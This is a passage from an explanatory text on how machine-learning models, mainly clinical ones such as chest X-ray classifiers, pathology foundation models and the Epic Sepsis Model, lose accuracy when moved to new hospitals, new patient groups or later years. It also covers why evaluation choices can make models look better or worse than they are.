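Retrained copies of a model belong in the top row. Their test scores differ by a few tenths of a point, so even when test and field scores fall very close to a line, the test scores are almost no help in predicting which copy is better in the field. Scores can scatter far more on a stress test aimed at a particular shortcut than on a rebuilt test set, as they did for the 100 copies of BERT on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

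Different designs can also have nearly the same test accuracy. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared 3,000 vision transformers (transformers that classify images) in three size groups. The gap between the most and least accurate designs in a group averaged 1.4 points on ordinary ImageNet and 3.8 points on shifted images, and reached 11.85 points on one kind of shift. The designs with the best test scores for their size were generally not the best on shifted images.

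The correlation between the two scores was highest on the mildest shift, and the spread in accuracy generally widened with more severe image corruptions. Such a narrow range of test scores would partly explain a low correlation, so these results do not rule out a linear relationship across a wider range of models. The 3,000 networks were also parts of three larger networks, whose weights they shared, so they may vary differently from networks trained separately.

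Narrow ranges do not explain every exception. On Camelyon17, field accuracy varied widely at every level of test accuracy, so the copies' scores did not closely follow a line.

### When to choose by test score

Choosing the model with the higher test score is reasonable when its lead is large compared with the scatter in field scores, and when field scores have risen linearly with test scores for similar models on similar shifts. Miller and colleagues point out that such linear trends often hold across a family of shifts, as they did from CIFAR-10 to several other image collections. A supplier therefore has some basis for trusting the ranking when moving a satellite model to a later year, but not when moving a tissue classifier to a new hospital. Teney and colleagues emphasise that a developer facing an unfamiliar shift can't tell in advance whether such a trend will hold.

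Besides being accurate, some systems must recognise inputs outside their task and pass them to a person. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested how well 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50 recognised such inputs. Detection improved with test accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. A hospital that relies on a model to flag these inputs needs to test that ability separately.

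When test scores are close, a large enough sample of labelled field cases is a better basis for choosing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined methods for correcting a model's reliance on shortcuts and chose their settings by validation scores averaged over groups. Those scores overstated final performance and, on one set of face photographs, led to a worse setting. According to the study, a model may get both examples right by luck when the validation set has only two from a minority group. The delivery firm would be much safer with 500 randomly chosen images from its vans. On that sample, the third camera model's 6.5-point advantage would be about three standard errors, enough to outweigh its quarter-point deficit on the test.

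## Testing clinical models on other hospitals' records

Hospital archives often hold scans and patient records along with doctors' diagnoses, which serve as labels, so researchers can test a finished model on stored cases from a hospital that played no part in its development. This is the usual form of external validation in medicine. Researchers compare the external score with the internal one, which comes from held-out cases at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

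### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) made what was, to their knowledge, the first such comparison for neural networks in radiology. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

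The team trained the same network design separately on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both combined, keeping all of each patient's images on the same side of the train-test split. The table gives the AUROC of each version.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (internal) | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 (internal) | 0.756 |
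| Both | 0.733 (internal) | 0.805 (internal) | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other model's hospital. The losses in Indiana were smaller and not statistically significant. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval for the NIH model there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a real drop of 0.05.

The model trained on both hospitals had the most misleading test score. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the combined test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, far above any score in the table, but within each hospital it ranked patients about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's data.

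### How recognising the hospital raises the score

In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher, with ties counted as half. The model ranks about 74% of these pairs correctly because the positive case is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from NIH. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie. The AUROC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues scored this rule on the real data and got 0.861.

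A network can learn the same rule if the images contain signs of where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The network could also identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from most of the image's 49 regions individually, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem.

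During training, the network makes fewer errors if it uses cues that identify the hospital, since an image from Mount Sinai is far more likely to show pneumonia. These cues also improve accuracy on the held-out test, which has the same mix of hospitals. The advantage disappears on images from Indiana, because knowing that an image comes from Indiana doesn't help to separate ill patients from healthy ones.

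Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker, so visible disease may have helped the model tell which hospital a patient came from. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the team built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of each group, but the share of cases from each hospital varied from group to group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
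|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed in prevalence, the better the model scored on internal tests, but this improvement never carried over to Indiana. When prevalence was equal, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. The Indiana scores have margins of error of about 0.09, so it is less certain that the imbalance also made the models worse there.

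If the two-hospital model were used for screening, with its threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in the combined test set, 28% of its alarms on that set would be correct. In Indiana, a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 cases would flag about 2,900 of the 3,807 images, and only 1.3% of those alarms would be correct. Pneumonia was rarer in Indiana, which explains part of the drop, but specificity also fell, from 71% to 23%.

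Training a model for one hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network classified portable X-rays as coming from the wards or the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted. The team noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

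If shortcuts cause the loss of accuracy at other hospitals, a model that can't use them should do better there. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, which depends partly on whether the patient can stand. The classifier outperformed a standard model on data from an outside hospital.

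### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such networks relied mostly on features other than signs of the disease. The networks appeared accurate in internal tests but failed at new hospitals.

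Developers had often taken the COVID-19 images from one collection and the healthy ones from another. This is the extreme case of the prevalence experiment, because a model can get the right answer just by recognising the source. DeGrave and colleagues call it a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts, and note that developers had gathered CT scans in the same way.

More careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks built to respond to only one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a model trained on the dataset could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated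 by medical professionals.

### How often radiology algorithms lose performance

Two failures don't show how common the problem is. The best available count comes from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), a systematic review of 83 studies published between 2015 and April 2021. It covers 86 algorithms, whose performance was measured on scales from 0 to 1.

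| Change from internal to external score | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fell by less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Held steady or improved | 16 | 19% |

Of the 86 algorithms, 70 did worse externally. Only about half would have if the two scores differed just by chance, so chance does not explain the losses as a group. Still, for more than half of the algorithms, the score fell by less than 0.05 or not at all.

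Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that predicted how much performance fell. They add in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it had a significant effect. The studies varied so much that the review could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives buyers no simple rule for identifying algorithms that will perform much worse at other hospitals.

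The improvements also need checking. The largest in the review was on a public collection of breast ultrasounds, and the researchers who reported it found that the collection contained very straightforward examples. The higher score there reflects the choice of images, as it does on the easier versions of the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

### Predicting recovery from schizophrenia

Models can also lose accuracy on external data when their inputs are questionnaires and blood tests, which give them no scanner to recognise. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five drug trials with 1,513 patients to predict who would be in remission from schizophrenia after four weeks. All five trials compared an antipsychotic with a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale. The researchers scored the predictions by balanced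 accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.50 for guessing.

The models averaged 0.72 on the patients used to train them, 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from another trial. They did better than chance in only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54, so adding more trials did not help.

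The paper's abstract contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance performance outside it, but most of that drop appears when the model is tested on any new patients, including those from the same trial. Performance falls from 0.60 on held-out patients in the same trial to 0.54 on patients in other trials. The 0.60 may be slightly high, because the team used the same held-out patients to choose the best of 400 settings.

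Chekroud and colleagues suggest that outcomes may depend too much on the context of each trial, though they also consider that the trials may have lacked the right data. Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that the models had too many inputs. Chekroud's main model used 217 predictors, many of them probably useless, and data from fewer than 1,500 patients.

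To test this, Hieronymus and colleagues pooled 18 trials and randomly split the patients into training and test groups, which removed any systematic difference between the two. With 33 predictors, the same kind of model averaged 0.58. Adding 184 predictors of random noise lowered the average to 0.54, the same as Chekroud's result across trials. A combination of five methods, with 33 predictors and more patients, reached 0.63 on held-out patients and 0.68 on three further trials not used in training.

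*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) also reports models that were about as accurate in a different group of patients. The two groups were 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 62% to 69% within a group and 64% to 66% when a model trained on one group was tested on the other.

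These results make it hard to attribute Chekroud's low scores to the change of trial alone. A model can score poorly on outside data because it learned little in training, and a small internal test may not reveal this. Even the better models have modest accuracy, so a score can be stable but still too low to be useful.

### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which each laboratory cuts, stains and scans in its own way. Since about 2023, developers have trained foundation models for this work. These large networks learn from huge collections of unlabelled tissue images and turn any new image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A hospital can then train a small classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labelled cases. Because the collections usually come from many laboratories, one might expect differences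 between laboratories not to affect the embeddings.

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten public models on 2,000 small images covering five cancers and five medical centres. Simple classifiers trained on the models' embeddings identified the cancer type with 69% to 83% accuracy and the medical centre with 93% to 99%.

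The centre also influenced the errors. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings. When it misclassified an image, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For the Phikon-v2 model, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

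Newer pathology models still encode which hospital a slide came from. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 of them on Camelyon, the family of lymph-node slides that also supplied the tumour-detection task in WILDS. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the models' features identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. It did almost as well (0.91) with features from a network trained on ordinary photographs instead of tissue, so the differences between hospitals are plain in the images themselves.

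An image's embedding can contain information about the hospital it came from but still depend more on the tissue it shows. For each image, Grisi and colleagues compared the embedding's distance to those of similar tissue from other hospitals with its distance to those of different tissue from the same hospital. The hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 9% of images in the best model and 99% in the worst. Models in which tissue mattered more also lost less accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on data that let them use the hospital as a shortcut.

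Whether the signature does harm therefore depends partly on the hospital that builds the final classifier. If its training slides from one laboratory are mostly malignant and those from another mostly benign, the classifier can repeat the pneumonia model's error. In a June 2026 account of its work on 20 foundation models, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tissue sample as normal because the sample came from a hospital associated with healthy samples.

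According to BIFOLD, corrections applied after training can substantially reduce such errors but not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that performance dropped across centres even when researchers both standardised the stain colours and adjusted the embeddings. BIFOLD's partner in the work, Aignostics, has an interest in the benchmark because it sells a foundation model that it promotes as more robust. However, Grisi and colleagues also found in independent tests that the signatures persist.

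Foundation models may still be the better choice. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve of them with older networks and found that they handled altered images and unfamiliar data better, though the largest were no better than mid-sized ones. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) cites a separate clinical benchmark in which foundation models' performance still varied appreciably between sites. All of this evidence is from pathology, so it doesn't show how strongly the equivalent models for X-rays and CT scans encode which hospital an image came from.

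### Limits of testing on stored cases

The review by Yu and colleagues covers only algorithms whose external results were published in a journal. Possible publication bias could make its figure of 81% too low or too high. Developers may not publish results for a model that failed elsewhere, while a failure of a well-known model is easy to publish. The figure is therefore not an estimate for all radiology algorithms, let alone for those that hospitals buy.

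A change in score may also reflect a different mix of patients. A model that detects advanced pneumonia more reliably than early pneumonia will have lower sensitivity at a clinic that sees mostly early cases, which doctors would also find harder. Radiology Business quotes researchers who found that internal validation overestimated the accuracy of both health professionals and algorithms. Few external validations include doctors reading the same images, so it is often unclear how much of a drop in accuracy is due to the model rather than the mix of patients.

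Hospitals can also differ in what they count as a positive case. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software marked an X-ray as positive for pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or in Indiana. A model that had learned this standard perfectly would produce false positives under a stricter one. But Zech and colleagues note that a model trained on noisy labels could also score higher on an outside dataset that a doctor had carefully selected and labelled than on its own test data.

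Passing an external test does not rule out shortcuts, because some of them work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues make this point about COVID-19, and Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, and it will score well wherever doctors use the same treatment. In an emergency department, it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Performance can also vary between outside hospitals, so a test at one may not be representative. Zech and colleagues cite a network for eye disease whose AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside datasets.

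Finally, tests on old records can't show how a model would affect care, because nobody acts on its predictions. In *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, Loots, Smits and colleagues (2022) developed a score for family doctors in the Netherlands who visit acutely ill adults at home. It gives one point for each of six signs, such as a temperature above 38°C or an altered mental state. Among the 357 patients used to develop it, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the doctors' own estimates, and the researchers report that it was robust in stored data from two emergency departments. It did better in external tests than the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial hospital alarm. But these results don't show whether doctors using the score would send the right patients to hospital sooner or send too many. Loots and colleagues recommend measuring its effects on referrals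 and patients before promoting it widely.

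## Clinical systems followed after deployment

Researchers have to follow a model in use to find out how it performs on a working ward, where test results arrive late and doctors act on its alarms. Several groups have followed the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems builds into its medical-records software. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment improves survival, so a warning is most valuable before doctors suspect sepsis.

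### The first version

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model used a form of logistic regression to calculate a score from each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other records, and updated it throughout the stay. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

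*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It correctly flagged the other 843, for a PPV of about 12%. All but 183 of those 843 patients were already getting antibiotics in time.

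Epic and the Michigan team measured somewhat different things, however. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used stricter clinical criteria and discarded scores from after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

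An earlier test helps separate the effect of changing hospitals from the effect of changing the definition of sepsis. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), whose team included an Epic employee, also used billing codes to define sepsis in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. They measured an AUROC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals, only slightly below Epic's range. The stricter definition may therefore account for much of the further drop to 0.63, although the hospitals also differed in other ways.

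PPV in Colorado was 44% at a threshold of 5. Much of the difference from Michigan's 12% arose because sepsis was more common in Colorado, where billing codes put it at 18% of stays, compared with 7% in Michigan. The Colorado figures imply a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of about 81%. With those values and Michigan's sepsis rate, PPV would have been about 20%.

The alarm also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits in 2023. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alarm, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time in the hospital stay, sensitivity was 41.5% and PPV was 31.4%. The first PPV is low partly because it counts 1,703 patients with sepsis outside the six-hour window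 as false alarms.

Neither PPV measures whether the alarm came early enough to help. Among patients who had both an alarm and sepsis, half of the alarms came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than average, differed from those in Epic's development data. They did not compare the alarm's accuracy between ethnic groups, so this explanation is untested. They also note that Epic developed the model with a different definition of sepsis.

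### What the doctors already suspected

The alarms may also have been late because the model relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model with access to these orders can use them to identify septic patients. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input.

Researchers tested this with the scores that version 1 had produced for 77,000 adults in routine use at Michigan (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to chance, for only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Similarly, in Colorado, the score reached the alarm threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, which doctors often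 order to check for sepsis.

A blood culture order works like a shortcut because it predicts sepsis well in complete records but is missing when a warning would be useful. To detect this problem in held-out records, evaluators have to remove everything added after doctors began to suspect sepsis.

### The second version at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Each hospital can tune the model on its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

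Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own validation. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also depended less than version 1 on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the analysis included only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

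The model's ability to rank patients therefore largely held up in use, but hospitals also need to know how many alarms will be correct. To compare the sites, the team set each site's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients it scored.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Specificity | Share with sepsis | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
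| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, 41 had sepsis, and the alarm flagged 60% of them, or about 25. It also flagged 17% of the 959 without sepsis, or about 163. So only about 25 of the 188 alerts were correct, a PPV of 13%. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because its sepsis rate was less than a third of Oregon's.

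Differences in thresholds make it hard for a hospital to rely on results from elsewhere. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of septic patients. Emory would have had more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. The scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, so a hospital needs its own labelled cases to find out how a given threshold will perform.

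These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis while Epic recommends ignoring version 2's scores. The scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count isn't available yet. The excluded patients made up 30.1% of septic patients at Michigan and between 9.8% and 20% at the other sites. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

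The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites made up only of large referral centres, where patients tend to be sicker and more often develop sepsis after admission. Results from another health system also suggest that performance depends heavily on the mix of patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, without showing its scores to clinicians. AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In two-thirds of the encounters, the emergency department sent the patient home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and they are comparatively easy to tell apart from septic patients, which raises the overall AUROC.

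Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test an untuned model, so it isn't clear how much local tuning contributed. A study of the untuned version at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, measured an AUROC of 0.86, although it defined organ dysfunction differently.

### One score per patient or one per prediction

The Tufts study also shows how much the result depends on the scoring method. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same model on the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The AUROC was 0.86 when they scored each patient once and 0.62 when they scored each prediction. PPV, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 14.5% to 4%.

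Version 2 makes a prediction every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week receives more than 600 predictions. The per-patient method keeps one score per patient, the highest in the eight hours before onset for those who develop sepsis and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. At each hour of the stay, the per-prediction method takes the highest score from the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis begins in the next eight. It then averages the hourly AUROCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

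The per-patient method gives more favorable results for two reasons. First, for patients with sepsis, it uses only the last eight hours before onset, so it ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. Second, patients without sepsis usually go home quickly, which leaves little time for one of their scores to rise by chance. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

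Both calculations used the same patients, model and period, so the drop from 0.86 to 0.62 isn't evidence of dataset shift. A developer could correctly report the first figure and a hospital could correctly measure the second, and both could still mistake the difference for a failure to generalise.

Whether to score per patient or per prediction depends on what the hospital does with the alarms. A per-patient score suits a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay. Per-prediction figures are closer to what nurses experience if they have to respond to each alarm, but these figures vary with the scoring method. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a four-hour window, and measured AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Tuttle and colleagues compare patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so giving higher scores soon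 after arrival, when most sepsis begins, probably improves the model's measured performance less.

Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it sounds, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones for the same patients.

Changing the definition of sepsis has a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with a definition designed for public-health surveillance. An evaluator therefore has to check that both scores use the same labels, unit of analysis and part of the patient's stay before attributing a lower field score to conditions in the field.

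### Retinal screening in Thailand

An accurate model can also be of little use if it can't process the inputs it receives. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed a model that detects the retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and can return a result in under ten minutes.

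Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Its developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

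Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease in them. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

Accuracy on the accepted images would not have shown any of this. If a model reads 80% of images and gets 95% of those right, it gives a correct answer for 76% of all images. A test set of good photographs can be used to estimate the 95% but not the 80%. Rejecting doubtful images may still be safer, since the alternative is to guess, but the clinic then has to find specialists for the patients whose images were rejected.

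Later results from the national screening programme were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed the system at nine primary care sites, where it gave 7,651 patients an immediate result and referral recommendation. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4% and its specificity was 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the regional specialists who checked each image as a safeguard.

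The model remained as accurate as specialists, and more sensitive, on patients in ordinary clinics. About 32% of patients received a referral, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight. Google helped fund the study, which excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues still advise programmes to plan for local conditions and workflows.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

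None of these studies compared patients whose clinics used the model with similar patients whose clinics didn't. The MASAI trial in Sweden made a similar comparison for breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI system. The system gave each mammogram a risk score and highlighted suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others.

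Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group. False-alarm rates were almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results, published in 2026, therefore compared how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, after a negative screen. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, which was what the researchers had set out to test.

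MASAI measured how radiologists performed with the system, so it doesn't show whether the model alone matched its held-out score. A screening programme may not need to know that to decide whether to adopt the system, but it does need to consider whether its own radiologists, equipment and patients resemble those in the trial.

### Changes over time

A system that works well when a hospital installs it may work less well later. When COVID-19 reached the US, nurses at Michigan reported too many sepsis alarms, and the hospital switched the alarms off in April 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case at each health system. The share of patients who set off version 1's alarm on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alarms rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

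This shows that the inputs changed, but not that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even an accurate model would have flagged more of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that even correct alarms can be a burden, and that hospitals had designed their response to alarms around bacterial infections.

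Stored records allow a better measurement of decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model that predicted sepsis in intensive care four hours after admission. Its developers trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Sensitivity fell by about 9 percentage points and specificity by about 8, so in a group of 100 later patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied. The researchers also used 1,500 unlabelled recent cases to adapt a model trained on data up to 2016, but the adapted model missed about as many sepsis cases as the unadapted one.

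The decline took place over most of a decade, during which nobody acted on the model's predictions. Performance may not decline over shorter periods. Dutta and colleagues calculated version 2's weekly performance during a study lasting nearly six months and found no drift.

### When doctors act on the alarms

Monitoring a live system is harder, because doctors act on its alarms and this can change patients' outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients on a ward, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment, and misses another 20 who would. Its PPV is 40% and its sensitivity is 67%. If doctors respond to every alarm and prevent shock in half of the 40, only 20 of the flagged patients go into shock. PPV calculated from the records then falls to 20% and sensitivity to 50%, although the model is as good as before.

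*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this as a model becoming a victim of its own success. A hospital that monitored only the measured scores might switch off an effective alarm because its success had lowered those scores. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, note that doctors' treatments in response to a prediction change the labels later used to evaluate the model.

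Alarms can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alarm may prompt them to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, and the alarm will then count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy of version 2. They consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 was introduced and all four health systems had already been using version 1's alarms. But that earlier use also means the records used to tune version 2 may reflect doctors' responses to version 1.

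The same problem affects evidence about deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis covering many kinds of alert system, pooled 18 studies that reported mortality and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. For version 1, Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They warn that greater awareness may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 septic patients die, and an alarm leads doctors to diagnose another 50 patients with mild sepsis who all survive, mortality among septic patients falls from 20% to 13% even though the same number die.

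A low score can also affect care. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk in which a model rates a patient as low-risk only because few test results are available. The score reassures the doctor, who then delays the tests that would have raised it, and the patient might have been better off without the model.

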